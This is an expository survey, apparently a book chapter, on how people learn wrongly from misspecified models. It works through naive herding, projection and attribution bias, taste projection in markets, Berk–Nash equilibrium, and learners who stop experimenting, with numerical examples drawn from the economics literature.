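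The first signal always carries half the total weight. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the log odds contained in each signal. Before adding her own signal, person t has log odds of 2^(t−1) times the sum

x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + …,

taken over everyone before her. Later terms in this sum are usually tiny, so it settles down to some number V, while the factor in front keeps doubling. Beliefs therefore race towards certainty in one direction or the other, depending on the sign of V, and the first few signals largely determine that sign. The endless supply of later signals cannot reverse it. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found that the original proof had not properly ruled out a V of zero, and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

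In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive followers became certain of the wrong state about 11% of the time. By the tenth person, 11.2% of naive followers gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of people who reasoned correctly. A Bayesian with a correct model cannot make such confident errors this often. If two states start out equally likely, such a Bayesian can be at least 99% sure of the wrong one in at most about 1% of cases.

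Eyster and Rabin prove that if a long line of naive followers all think one state is between 90% and 99% likely, the other state is in fact more likely. With so much apparent agreement, the followers' beliefs would have risen to near certainty unless later private signals had kept favoring the other state.

Naive followers can also do worse than people with no information. If loss is the fourth power of the error, always reporting a probability of one half gives a loss of 1/16, while the followers' long-run average loss is about 1/9. With squared error the comparison reverses, because always reporting one half then gives a loss of 1/4. Even when three naive people take turns forever and receive a new private signal each time, they can all become certain of a falsehood, although any of them would have learned the truth alone.

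In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) measured how common this naivety is. They gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of all the numbers received so far, including her own. When people moved one at a time, the correct method was to add their own number to the last entry and ignore the earlier entries, which the last one already reflected. About 75% did this, while the other 25% neglected the redundancy, which led to too much imitation but only mild losses.

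In the second version, four people moved at once, which makes the right answer much less intuitive. Suppose the first four numbers add up to 10 and the next four to 2. Each person in the second round adds 10 to her own number, so the second-round entries total 42. Someone in the third round should enter 12 plus her own number. To get the 12, she must subtract the first-round total from 42 three times. If she instead adds up every entry she sees, she gets 52. Even in the most transparent cases, participants subtracted earlier entries only 35% of the time. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a theoretical result of Eyster and Rabin that people often need to go against some earlier choices, because imitation by earlier people makes group behaviour so redundant.

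A participant who fails to subtract may not be neglecting correlation, since she might reasonably doubt that the people before her did their sums correctly. Enke and Zimmermann's design avoids this problem by using computers as intermediaries.

### When society still learns

Three quarters of the participants in the simple version handled redundancy correctly, so a society of only naive followers is an extreme case. *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) studies followers who know that some earlier choices were imitation but misjudge how many. A share p of people see earlier choices, and the others rely on their private signals. The followers are certain that this share is p̂. Eyster and Rabin's assumption corresponds to p = 1 and p̂ = 0.

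Bohren proves that the outcome depends on two thresholds, one on each side of the true share p. If the followers' estimate p̂ is between them, followers eventually learn the truth. If it is below the lower threshold, they become certain of either the truth or a falsehood. If it is above the upper one, their beliefs never settle.

Suppose that private signals alone lead to the right choice three quarters of the time and that 60% of people are followers. If the followers are almost certain of a falsehood, about 70% of choices will be wrong, because the followers and a quarter of everyone else will choose wrongly. Nearly all the correct choices must come from people using their own signals, so each one favors the truth by three to one. A wrong choice might be imitation, so the more imitation the followers suspect, the weaker it is as evidence for the falsehood. By Bohren's formulas, the wrong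 choices outweigh the correct ones if followers think that less than about 37% of people are followers.

When the followers are right, about 90% of choices agree with them, which puts the upper threshold at about 78%. Followers who suspect more imitation than that discount agreement so heavily that the 10% of choices that disagree keep weakening their belief, even though it is true.

Society also learns the truth, however naive the followers are, if there are few enough of them. In this example, if less than a third of people follow, correct choices outnumber wrong ones even when every follower is wrong. How followers overcount also matters. Bohren contrasts naive herding with a model by Guarino and Jehiel in which the excess weight on an early signal grows steadily over time instead of doubling. Later evidence can then outweigh the early signal, and society learns the truth.

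The followers' mistake about p lasts because nobody finds out what earlier people had seen. Counting choices might reveal the mistake, but the gap between expected and observed agreement can be small. In the numerical case, followers who are sure of a falsehood and think that nobody imitates expect 75% of people to agree with them, and they see about 70%.

Bohren uses the example of parents who refuse vaccines because other parents do to argue that health officials should publish the evidence early and often. If everyone had a correct model, the timing of a public health campaign would not affect what people believed in the long run. But when parents mistake imitation for independent judgement, a late campaign has to overcome a belief that has grown stronger in the meantime. Bohren also cites an experiment by Ziegelmeyer and others in which some participants had a better signal than everyone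 before them and should always have followed it. They went against two identical earlier choices 65% of the time, but against five or more only 15% of the time, as one would expect if they mistook the extra choices for extra evidence.

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, extend the analysis to societies whose members have different wrong models. For each situation in which everyone is certain of something, they check whether beliefs close to it tend to move towards it or away from it. In the working paper, they use this method to show that people learn the truth if all their models are close enough to correct. This result is not obvious, because small errors could add up over an endless sequence of choices. They note that Frick, Iijima and Ishii found that it fails when there are infinitely many possible states.

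Society learns the truth under a wider range of conditions when followers vary widely in how much redundancy they overlook than when they all make the same intermediate error. But when people vary in how many steps ahead they reason about others, groups can become and remain certain of opposite conclusions, even though they keep seeing each other's choices.

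## Projection bias about one's own future tastes and about other people

Loewenstein and colleagues put projection bias about one's own future tastes into a single formula. Let u(c, s) be the enjoyment a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state could be her hunger, her mood or the standard of living she is used to. If she is in state s′ today, she predicts that her enjoyment in state s will be

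(1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she assumes that she will feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose a meal is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, and α is 0.5. If she shops while hungry for a meal she will eat when full, she predicts 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. At a price of 6 she buys it and loses 2. If she instead shops while full for a meal she will eat when hungry, she again predicts 7, and she turns it down at a price of 8 although it would have been worth 10.

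Loewenstein and colleagues find this pattern in an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some workers chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of these two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
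|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The workers who chose in the same state in which they would eat did not have to predict their tastes in a different state, so 78% and 26% can stand for true tastes. The other two figures lie between them, as the formula implies. If the percentages are treated, roughly, as utilities, α is about 0.31 for the hungry choosers and 0.42 for the full ones, but the formula allows only one value for both. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the formula is too restrictive as a general definition, because people may predict better from one state than from another.

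People also underestimate how far they will adapt to lasting changes. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people in one study predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on long-term dialysis, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. The two groups might have read the scale differently, though the gap widened when the scale was more precise. Another study avoided this problem by questioning people who were waiting for a kidney transplant, then questioning the same people a year later. Those who received a transplant had predicted a higher quality of life than they later reported, and those who did not had predicted a lower one.

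Noise is a possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to it, but they often find it more irritating over time. The formula cannot produce this error because it places every prediction between the person's present taste and her future one.

### Buying for today's weather

A mistake about tastes costs more when the purchase lasts for years. Suppose a tent will last 100 days, half of them sunny and half dull, and is worth $3 to its owner on each sunny day and $1 on each dull one. The tent is worth $200 in total, but a shopper with an α of 0.5 values it at $250 on a sunny day and $150 on a dull one.

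If she visits the shop only once, she is as likely to wrongly pass up the tent at $180 as to wrongly buy it at $220. If she visits on five separate days, the chance that at least one is sunny is 97%, so she will almost certainly buy the tent at either price, even though it is worth buying only at $180. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people with projection bias will on average buy too many durable goods, since it is easier to go back to a shop than to undo a purchase.

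Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied mail orders for cold-weather items, where returns can reveal customers' regret. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day will tend to overestimate how much she will want it later, so she should be more likely to return it. They estimate that a 30°F drop in temperature on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. The effect is small, but a customer without the bias would have no obvious reason to be more likely to return a coat because she ordered it on a cold day.

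In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse and co-authors look for the same error in much larger purchases. Using data on more than forty million vehicle transactions, they find that sales of convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars depend heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. They also find, using data on four million house sales, that a swimming pool or central air conditioning adds more to the price of a house that sells in summer, although the buyer will live there through every season.

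Weather can also affect purchases without projection bias. Buchheim and Kolaska, who study advance ticket orders for an outdoor cinema, point out that people may expect today's weather to continue, or that the weather may draw their attention to particular features of what they are buying, such as a convertible's roof on a sunny day. The explanation matters for learning, because a buyer who expects too many sunny days has a false belief that she could check against weather records, while a buyer with projection bias may forecast the weather perfectly and still misjudge how much she will enjoy an open car in November.

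### When the product gets the blame

The hungry shopper expected a meal worth 7 and got one worth 4. She would learn about her bias if she attributed the shortfall of 3 to her hunger, but she could instead conclude that the meal was not very good.

In a Bayesian version of her error, suppose she is certain that being full takes only 3 off the value of any meal, when it really takes off 6, and she treats the quality of this particular meal as a free parameter. (This fixed wrong belief replaces the 2003 formula, in which her prediction changes with her present hunger.) If she eats the meal only when full, she will learn that it is worth 4 to her then, and infer that it would be worth 7 if she were hungry. From then on, her predictions are exactly right whenever she eats it, but she still has the wrong belief about hunger. That belief leads her to turn down the meal at a price of 8 on an evening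 when she is hungry and it would be worth 10.

If she eats the meal equally often in both states, no value of the free parameter fits perfectly. With normally distributed random variation, the best-fitting hypothesis is that the meal is worth 8.5 when she is hungry and 5.5 when she is full. She is then pleasantly surprised by 1.5 when hungry and disappointed by 1.5 when full. These surprises average out to zero, so she would notice the pattern only if she tracked her hungry and full meals separately, and under her model she has no reason to. Someone certain that hunger makes no difference would settle on 7 for both states.

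Economists call the tendency to credit or blame a product for the state in which one tried it attribution bias. Olssen and Rafey (2020), in *Recitation 10*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, write it in nearly the same form as projection bias:

(1 − γ) u(c, s) + γ u(c, s₀),

where s₀ is the state in which the person last consumed the product and γ measures the bias. Someone who is now full, but last ate the meal when hungry, values it at 7 if γ is 0.5. That is the same figure as the hungry shopper's, though for a different reason, since it comes from her past hunger and not her present hunger. An experiment therefore has to vary the first state and hold the present one fixed.

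Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019) tested this using thirst in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*. They gave some participants three cups of water and others half a cup, then had everyone mix and taste an unfamiliar drink of milk, orange juice and sugar. The thirstier group enjoyed it more, which is not a mistake in itself. But when participants were asked again later, in a neutral state, those who had been thirsty the first time were also more willing to have the drink again. The researchers found a similar effect among thousands of amusement park visitors, who were more likely to return, and to say they would, if the weather had been pleasant on their last trip.

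The article by Haggag and colleagues may have been retracted. An index at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics labels it as retracted but gives no reason. The label may refer to a duplicate record, because another university library lists the article under a second identifier.

Separate evidence comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, which decides when first-year students take their required courses. In *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions*, Haggag, Patterson and colleagues (2019) found that students whose section of a course met at 7:30 a.m. were about 10% less likely to major in that subject than students who took the course later in the day. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood*, the data cover more than 18,000 students between 2001 and 2017, and each extra class immediately before a course reduced the chance of majoring in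 its subject by about 12%. The students seem to have mistaken their tiredness for a dislike of the subject. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for grades, which makes it less likely that students learned less while tired and sensibly avoided a subject they were weak in. Still, nobody observed what the students thought, so the researchers inferred attribution bias by ruling out other explanations.

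People can misattribute surprise, just as they can thirst or fatigue. *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias* describes experiments in which participants worked on one of two unfamiliar tasks, one much more unpleasant than the other. Some knew beforehand which task they would get, and others were assigned one at random just before they started. Hours later, people who had got the less unpleasant task by luck were more willing to do it again than people who had expected it. The lucky group appear to have mistaken their relief for a quality of the task.

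Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) show that if losses affect such a person more than gains, in the long run she becomes too pessimistic about anything that varies, in proportion to how much it varies. Suppose one job pays $4 or $6 a day with equal probability and another pays $0 or $10. Each dollar above her expectation feels like an extra 50 cents, and each dollar below it feels like the loss of an extra dollar. If she mistakes these feelings for part of the pay, her expectation settles at about $4.86 for the first job and $4.29 for the second, although both average $5. More experience confirms these estimates because she keeps having the disappointments that produced them.

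Disappointment can therefore make a person more cautious about a product without teaching her anything about her tastes. Prompting people to think about how their tastes will change seems to help more. Loewenstein and colleagues report that healthy people's predictions about illness moved closer to patients' own reports after researchers asked them to consider how people adapt. Asking them to think about the rest of life, and not just the illness, made their predictions worse. The benefit of the adaptation prompt resembles Enke and Zimmermann's finding that a hint reduced correlation neglect much more than trading experience did, though the experiments are too different to compare closely.

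### Assuming that others share one's tastes

A similar formula seems to describe how people judge each other's tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment in which participants who had received a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while those without one offered $1.85. The researchers then paid each side for accurately guessing the other's price. Sellers guessed buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed sellers would ask $4.39. Both sides knew which way ownership affects value, but their guesses were only a little more than halfway from their own price to the other side's. The implied α is 0.46 for sellers and 0.44 for buyers.

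This error matters more when people use each other's choices to judge quality. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2023), in *Quality is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of Inês, who loves exercise, and Peter, who does not but whose doctor wants him to get fit. Both read how many people have joined a new fitness programme. Inês thinks most people are nearly as keen on exercise as she is, so the number seems low to her and she concludes that the programme can't be very good. Peter thinks most people would rather stay at home, so the same number leads him to think the programme is good.

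Suppose the programme's quality is worth $20 to everyone, and personal taste adds or subtracts up to $10, with every taste in that range equally common. The first customers know the quality, and half of them join at a price of $20. Inês's taste adds $6, and she thinks that everyone else's taste lies halfway between its true value and hers. She therefore believes that the typical person's taste adds $3. Since half of the customers joined at $20, she infers that the quality is worth only $17. Peter, whose taste subtracts $6, makes the same error and infers $23.

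In general, if ω is the true quality, p the price that earlier customers paid and t a person's own taste, she infers a quality of

(1 − α) ω + α (p − t).

The stronger a person's taste for the product, the lower she estimates its quality. A higher price also raises everyone's estimate. If the programme had cost $24, only 30% would have joined, and Inês would have put its quality at $19 and Peter at $25. Both underestimate how much tastes vary, so they expect a high price to drive away more people than it does. When more customers stay than they expected, Inês and Peter take it as a sign of quality.

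Her willingness to pay is the inferred quality plus her own taste t, which equals (1 − α)(ω + t) + αp. This lies between the product's true value to her and the old price. Because everyone's valuation has moved towards the old price, a small price cut attracts far more new buyers than it would without the bias. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato show that a seller who understands this will start with a high price, to raise later customers' valuations, and then reduce it.

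In the same example, suppose a seller with no costs serves two groups in turn, and only the first knows the quality, while the second has to infer it. If nobody projected, the seller would do best to charge $15 both times, and three quarters of each group would join. With projection, the best prices are $20 and then $15. Half of the first group joins, then all of the second, including Peter, who pays $15 for something worth $14 to him. Revenue per pair of customers, one from each group, rises from $22.50 to $25. In the authors' two-period model, a high price followed by a lower one is a general result. They also prove that prices decline over any number of periods when tastes are evenly spread.

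Peter cannot learn from his purchase in this model, because each customer buys at most once and then leaves the market. In an extension, people can choose when to buy at a fixed price. The keenest people buy first, and those who wait underestimate how much keener the early buyers were. Too many of those who waited then buy, and they are disappointed on average.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato cite an experiment by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch that supports the central prediction. Participants judged the value of gift cards for various businesses from the choices of people with private information. Those who liked a business more formed a lower opinion of its card's value, just as Inês formed a lower opinion of the fitness programme.

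The harm from taste projection depends on whether a person needs to know what others want. *Inferential Errors in Social Learning and Markets* (Gagnon-Bartsch, 2014) compares auctions for an item whose value to each bidder is purely a matter of taste. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so each bidder wants to bid just enough to beat her rivals, and projection leads bidders to overbid on average. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's best strategy is then to bid what the item is worth to her whatever the others do, so a mistake about their tastes does her no harm.

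### One choice for everyone, or endless fads

When people learn only from what others choose, taste projection can prevent a whole society from learning. Gagnon-Bartsch considers investors who are unsure which of two assets, A and B, is safer and which offers the higher return. They have some private information and see each other's choices. Suppose 75% of them want safety and 25% want high returns. In his setting, investors who knew these percentages would eventually learn the truth, and each group would choose the asset that suited it.

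Now suppose that each group believes it is the majority, and that early choices favour A. The safety-seekers conclude that A is the safe asset. The return-seekers believe that most people want high returns, so they take A's popularity as evidence that it has the higher return. Both groups then choose A. Each had expected some people with the other taste to choose B, so the unanimous choice of A seems to confirm its belief even more strongly. Everyone becomes certain that A is right for them, but one group must be mistaken. If early choices favour the risky asset, the 75% who want safety end up with the wrong one.

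Weaker projection produces a different result. Gagnon-Bartsch simulates a case in which one group makes up 75% of the population but thinks it makes up 80%, while the other group thinks the first makes up 55%. Both groups now agree on who the majority is. Suppose the larger group wants safety and everybody has correctly concluded that A is safe, so 75% choose it. The safety-seekers expected 80%, so they suspect that some people like themselves have private information against A. As the shortfall continues, they lose confidence and switch to B.

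The return-seekers were already choosing B, so hardly anyone now chooses A. Because the return-seekers believe that 55% of people want safety, they can explain A's low share only by supposing that A is the risky asset after all, so they switch to A. This raises A's share to 25%. The safety-seekers had expected 20%, so they begin to doubt that A is risky, and beliefs start to move back. No shared conclusion lasts, and opinions move in cycles that resemble fads.

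Observing more choices can also strengthen the original bias. If investors are unsure how common each taste is and try to learn this too, a return-seeker who sees everyone choosing A may conclude that nearly everyone wants high returns. She overlooks that the others may have chosen A because they believe it is safe. Gagnon-Bartsch shows that a small initial bias can grow this way until people of every type think their own taste is the most common.

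### Assuming that others know what one knows

In *The Biases of Others*, Danz, Madarasz and Wang ran an experiment to test whether people make the error of information projection and whether they expect others to make it. He and Libgober's firms can make the same error about a rival.

In one study, people with inside information overestimated how often others would succeed at a task. The people being judged expected informed judges to overestimate them, and invested less as a result. But they underestimated how biased the judges were.

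The experiment tested Madarász's theory of projection equilibrium, which uses a single number ρ for both errors. Suppose 40% of people can solve a puzzle, and a judge who has seen the answer has a ρ of 0.3. She gives a weight of 0.3 to everyone knowing what she knows, so she predicts that 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 100% = 58% will solve it. Someone about to attempt the puzzle, with the same ρ, makes the same kind of mistake about the judge. This solver gives a weight of 0.3 to the judge being equally uninformed and saying 40%, and a weight of 0.7 to the judge's real answer of 58%, so on average the solver expects the judge to say about 53%. That implies a bias of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which underestimates the judge's true bias of 0.3 by 0.09, or ρ². Danz and colleagues found that the way the two errors varied across participants closely matched this prediction.

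These participants projected onto others while knowing, at least in part, that others were projecting onto them. A prior of zero on projection in general would not fit them, because someone with that prior could not expect projection in other people. If a dogmatic belief causes the error, it must be a narrower one about what the other person knows in that particular case.

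## When the learner's own actions produce the data

Berk's theorem covers a learner who only observes data. Most people who neglect correlation or project onto others also act on their beliefs, and their actions affect what they see next. A firm that misjudges its rival chooses the wrong output, which changes the market price from which the firm learns. A false belief can therefore lead to actions whose results seem to confirm it.

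### A dealer who offers too little

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a buyer who neglects a correlation. In a numerical version of their example, a used-car dealer makes each car owner one offer. Owners' valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, and each car is worth $3,000 more to the dealer than to its owner. Owners sell if the offer is at least as high as their valuation. The dealer knows how many owners will accept any offer, but is certain their valuations are unrelated to what the cars are worth to her. She treats the average value of a car as a free parameter and estimates it from the cars she buys.

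Suppose she starts by offering $3,000, which is the most profitable offer. The owners who accept value their cars at $1,500 on average, so the cars are worth an average of $4,500 to her. She thinks they would be worth that much on average at any price, so she lowers her offer to $2,250, half of $4,500, which would be the best offer if she were right. But the lower offer attracts worse cars, worth only $4,125 to her on average, so she lowers her offer again.

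She ends up offering $2,000 for cars worth $4,000, and $4,000 is exactly the value she expects. She thinks a higher offer would only bring her more cars, but it would also bring her better ones. This mistake reduces her average profit from $450 to $400 per owner she approaches.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The dealer's final offer and belief form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. This is a steady state that meets two conditions. The learner's actions are optimal given her beliefs, and her beliefs put weight only on the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce. Let K(θ, x) be the KL divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth when she takes action x, and let σ(x) be the share of the time that she takes it. The best-fitting hypotheses minimise

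Σ σ(x) K(θ, x),

where the sum runs over all her actions. Since her actions determine the weights, a change in what she does can change which hypothesis fits best. For the dealer, the best-fitting average value is $4,500 when she offers $3,000 and $4,000 when she offers $2,000.

In a Nash equilibrium, people also have correct beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently, so the dealer would offer $3,000. Self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine developed in 1993, requires beliefs to be correct only about what people observe. A dealer whose model allows for the truth about car quality could also keep offering $2,000 if she had never offered more and happened to expect no better cars at a higher price. She would learn the truth if she made a series of higher offers.

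Berk–Nash equilibrium is more permissive because people can also be wrong about what they observe, as long as no hypothesis in their model fits the data better. The dealer's predictions are correct at $2,000, but other learners make prediction errors that never go away.

### Prices that never settle

If a learner's actions settle down, they settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo explain that once she takes nearly the same action every time, her observations come from nearly the same process, so her beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit that process. If she still takes that action, it must be optimal under those beliefs. This argument does not guarantee that her actions will settle.

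In an example that Nyarko published in 1991, a learner's actions and beliefs never settle. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a seller can charge $2 or $10. Average demand is 42 units at a price of zero and falls by 4 units for each extra dollar. She therefore sells an average of 34 units at $2, for revenue of $68, and 2 units at $10, for revenue of $20. She correctly believes that demand follows a straight line, but she is certain that it starts between 33 and 40 units and falls by between 3 and 3.5 units per dollar.

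If she always charges $2, the best-fitting line starts at 40 and falls by 3 per dollar. It correctly implies 34 sales at $2, but it also implies 10 sales at $10. That would bring in $100, so she raises her price. If she always charges $10, every best-fitting line correctly implies 2 sales at that price, but it also implies at least 26 at $2. That would bring in more than $50, so she lowers her price again.

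Although the seller's price keeps changing, the share of the time she spends at each price converges. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove results of this kind by tracking how often the learner takes each action. If $10 makes up less than 1/36 of her past prices, the best-fitting line makes $10 look more profitable than $2, so she charges $10 and its share rises. If it makes up more than 1/36, $2 looks more profitable, so she charges $2 and the share of $10 falls. As her choices accumulate, each new one changes the share less, so the share converges to 1/36. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which even these shares never converge.

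When the seller charges $10 1/36 of the time and $2 otherwise, she expects to sell about 33.3 units at $2 but sells 34, and expects to sell about 6.7 at $10 but sells 2. These errors never go away, so the steady state is not self-confirming. Yet she expects $66.67 in revenue at either price, and her actual revenue averages the same amount, so she would not notice the errors if she checked only her average revenue.

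### Small errors with large effects

A small error can also lead a learner to a completely false belief. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which a person tests her own ability. If she puts effort x into a test, she passes with probability 0.31 + 0.2x if her ability is low and 0.31 + 0.4x if it is high. She is certain that the constant is 0.30 rather than 0.31, an error of only one percentage point.

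Suppose her ability is low. As she becomes surer of this, she has less reason to test herself, and her effort falls towards zero. At an effort of 0.05 she passes 32% of the time. She would expect 31% if her ability were low and 32% if it were high, so the results favour high ability, as they do at any lower effort. Her belief that her ability is low therefore cannot last. If she becomes nearly certain that her ability is high, her effort is also low, and the results support that belief. In the long run she becomes certain that her ability is high, whether or not it is.

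Projection can have a similar effect when two people learn together. Esponda and Pouzo cite work by Murooka and Yamamoto on two people whose actions jointly determine an outcome. Each sees the outcome but not the other's action, and assumes the other shares her beliefs. If they are also slightly wrong about another feature of their situation, then under some technical conditions their beliefs have no chance of staying close to the truth.

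### Misguided learning

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an overconfident person who must learn about something outside herself to choose the best action. They find that in many situations learning takes her further from the truth and makes her perform worse.

Kaji and colleagues use a linear setting that makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a worker's output is α + βx plus random noise, where x is her effort. The intercept α is her average output without effort, and the slope β is the return to effort. Effort costs her x²/2, so her best choice is x = β. The true values are α = 0 and β = 2. She overrates her ability and is certain that α is 0.75, but she treats β as a free parameter.

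If she keeps her effort at x for a long time, her output averages 2x. She attributes 0.75 of it to her ability and the rest to her effort, so she infers a slope of

(2x − 0.75) / x = 2 − 0.75/x.

The table follows her from the correct effort of 2, assuming that she learns from each level of effort before moving to the next.

| Effort | Average output | Slope she infers | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
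| 2 | 4 | 1.625 | 2 |
| 1.625 | 3.25 | 1.538 | 1.93 |
| 1.538 | 3.08 | 1.512 | 1.89 |
| 1.5 (steady state) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

When her output falls short of her expectations, she blames the return to effort and works less. The 0.75 that she wrongly credits to ability is then a larger part of her output, so the return to effort looks even lower. If she pooled all her past results, her estimate of the return would fall more slowly but settle at the same value. At that value she predicts an output of 0.75 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 3, which matches her average output, so her results give her no reason to change her beliefs.

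A slope of 0.5 also meets both conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but her beliefs move away from it. If her effort is slightly higher, at 0.6, she infers a slope of 0.75 and works harder still.

Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. If the worker is certain that the intercept is −0.75, she overestimates the return to effort and works too hard, but the harder she works, the smaller the error is relative to her output. Her effort settles at about 2.32, and she loses 0.05 per period, compared with 0.125 for the overconfident worker.

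The theory has some experimental support. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased participants experiment did not help them and sometimes made their beliefs less accurate.

Now suppose that the overconfident worker's employer sets her effort at 1 half the time and 3 the other half. Her output averages 2 and 6, and no slope fits both if the intercept is 0.75. With normally distributed noise, the best-fitting slope is the one that minimises the squared errors:

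(1 × 1.25 + 3 × 5.25) / (1² + 3²) = 1.7.

She then expects outputs of 2.45 and 5.85, so her actual output is 0.45 lower than expected at low effort and 0.15 higher at high effort. Her slope estimate is better than the 1.5 she reached when she chose her own effort, but it never reaches 2. The prediction errors persist, but she has to attribute them to chance as long as she is certain of the intercept.

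### Stopping before the second interview

In the examples so far, a learner always sees the result of her action. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies people who stop looking once they find something good enough, and so never see what would have come next. They have the gambler's fallacy, which is also an error about correlation, because they expect successive draws to be negatively correlated when the draws are independent.

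The main example is a manager who can interview up to two candidates for each job. If she likes the first, she hires that person and never meets the second. Otherwise she hires the second. She therefore meets second candidates only after disappointing first ones, when she thinks a good candidate is due. She attributes a good second candidate to luck evening out, but concludes from a bad one that the pool of candidates is poor.

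Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true average qualities of first and second candidates, and let c be the lowest quality she accepts in a first candidate. For each point by which the first candidate falls below average, she expects the second to be γ points better. When quality follows a normal distribution, she estimates the average quality of second candidates as

μ₂ − γ(μ₁ − E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c]),

where the last term is the average quality of the first candidates she rejects. Suppose both true averages are 50, the standard deviation is 10 and γ is 0.5. If she starts with the best cutoff, 50, the candidates she rejects average about 42, and she estimates the second candidates at 46.

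Her pessimism makes her lower the cutoff to about 47.3. The first candidates she rejects are then worse, so she expects even better luck afterwards, and her estimate falls further when it does not come. In the steady state, her cutoff is about 46.6 and her estimate is 44.9. Her hires are only about a quarter of a point worse on average as a result, so even a large error about the pool can have little effect on the quality of her hires.

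This steady state is not self-confirming. She expects the second candidate's quality to be about 55 after a first candidate of quality 30, and about 47 after one of quality 45. The true average is 50 in both cases. Her errors average zero, as the hungry diner's did, so she would notice them only if she compared results after different first candidates.

If the manager always interviewed both candidates, she would correctly estimate both averages, even though she would still have the gambler's fallacy. In He's model, subsidising longer searches makes managers less pessimistic because they become choosier about first candidates and so meet second candidates after a wider range of first ones. This policy would work even if its designer did not know the true quality of the pool.

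### Open-minded learners who stop experimenting

All these people are certain of something false, but Kaji and colleagues prove that learners can go wrong without any such belief. Their learner also sees an outcome of α + βx plus noise, but she is uncertain about both the intercept and the slope. Her normal prior gives some weight to every region of possible values, so her model contains the truth.

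To tell the slope from the intercept, she has to vary her effort, x. If the true intercept is 0, the true slope is 2, and she always chooses an effort of 1.5, she will learn that her output averages 3. But an intercept of 0.75 and a slope of 1.5 would also produce that average, so she cannot tell which pair is correct. Kaji and colleagues measure her knowledge of the slope by V, the precision (one over the variance) of her belief about it. Once she has many observations, each new action adds to V roughly the square of its distance from her average past action. She learns the truth only if V grows without limit.

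Random noise keeps changing her estimate of the slope, and she changes her effort in response, so one might expect her to get enough variation by accident. But an effort close to her past average reveals little about the slope, so she revises her estimate only slightly, and her next effort is also close to the average. Each period multiplies the distance from the average by approximately

1 + (k/V)ε,

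where k measures how strongly her action responds to her estimate of the slope and ε is the random noise. This factor averages one, but the distance still tends to shrink. For example, if the factor were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, one of each would multiply the distance by 0.75. The shrinking slows down as V grows, so most of the proof consists of showing that it remains fast enough to keep V finite.

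The argument requires her choices to respond smoothly to her beliefs and to meet a condition called transversality. Let h(a, b) be the action she would take if she were sure that the intercept is a and the slope is b. Suppose she raises her estimate of the slope by a small amount d and lowers her estimate of the intercept by h × d. Her predicted output at her current action stays the same, so no result of that action can tell her whether the revision was right. Transversality means that the revision would nevertheless change her action. In symbols,

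h_b ≠ h × h_a,

where h_a and h_b are the rates at which her action changes with the intercept and the slope. The worker's effort equals her estimate of the slope, so h_b is 1, h_a is 0, and the condition holds.

The condition fails for someone who always aims for a fixed output, because the same revision leaves her on target and gives her no reason to act differently. Kaji and colleagues describe a learner of this kind who starts with beliefs concentrated near the truth and discovers it with probability close to one. Responding to beliefs can prevent learning, because a learner whose action responds to her estimate of the slope can drift by chance towards her past average, where she gets too little information to move away again.

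When these conditions hold, the learner's estimate of the slope converges to a false value with probability one, for almost every true intercept and slope. The theorem does not give the size of the error, which may be small, and an estimate based on limited information is almost never exactly right. The learner also remains uncertain about the slope, whereas the dogmatic worker becomes sure of the wrong one. An open-minded learner who understands her own decision rule knows from the start that she will never fully learn the slope.

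A second theorem shows that a large error can last too. Suppose the learner's prior is centred on an intercept of 0.75 and a slope of 1.5, the belief on which the overconfident worker settled. If the prior is concentrated enough, she will stay close to this belief with probability arbitrarily close to one, even though her prior gives some weight to values near the truth. The same holds for a slope of 0.5, which the dogmatic worker's beliefs moved away from.

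The theorem therefore does not need a prior of exactly zero, but it makes another strong assumption, that the learner starts out nearly certain of how much she will produce at her usual effort and confident in the wrong slope. The result does not imply that someone who starts out slightly overconfident will stay that way.

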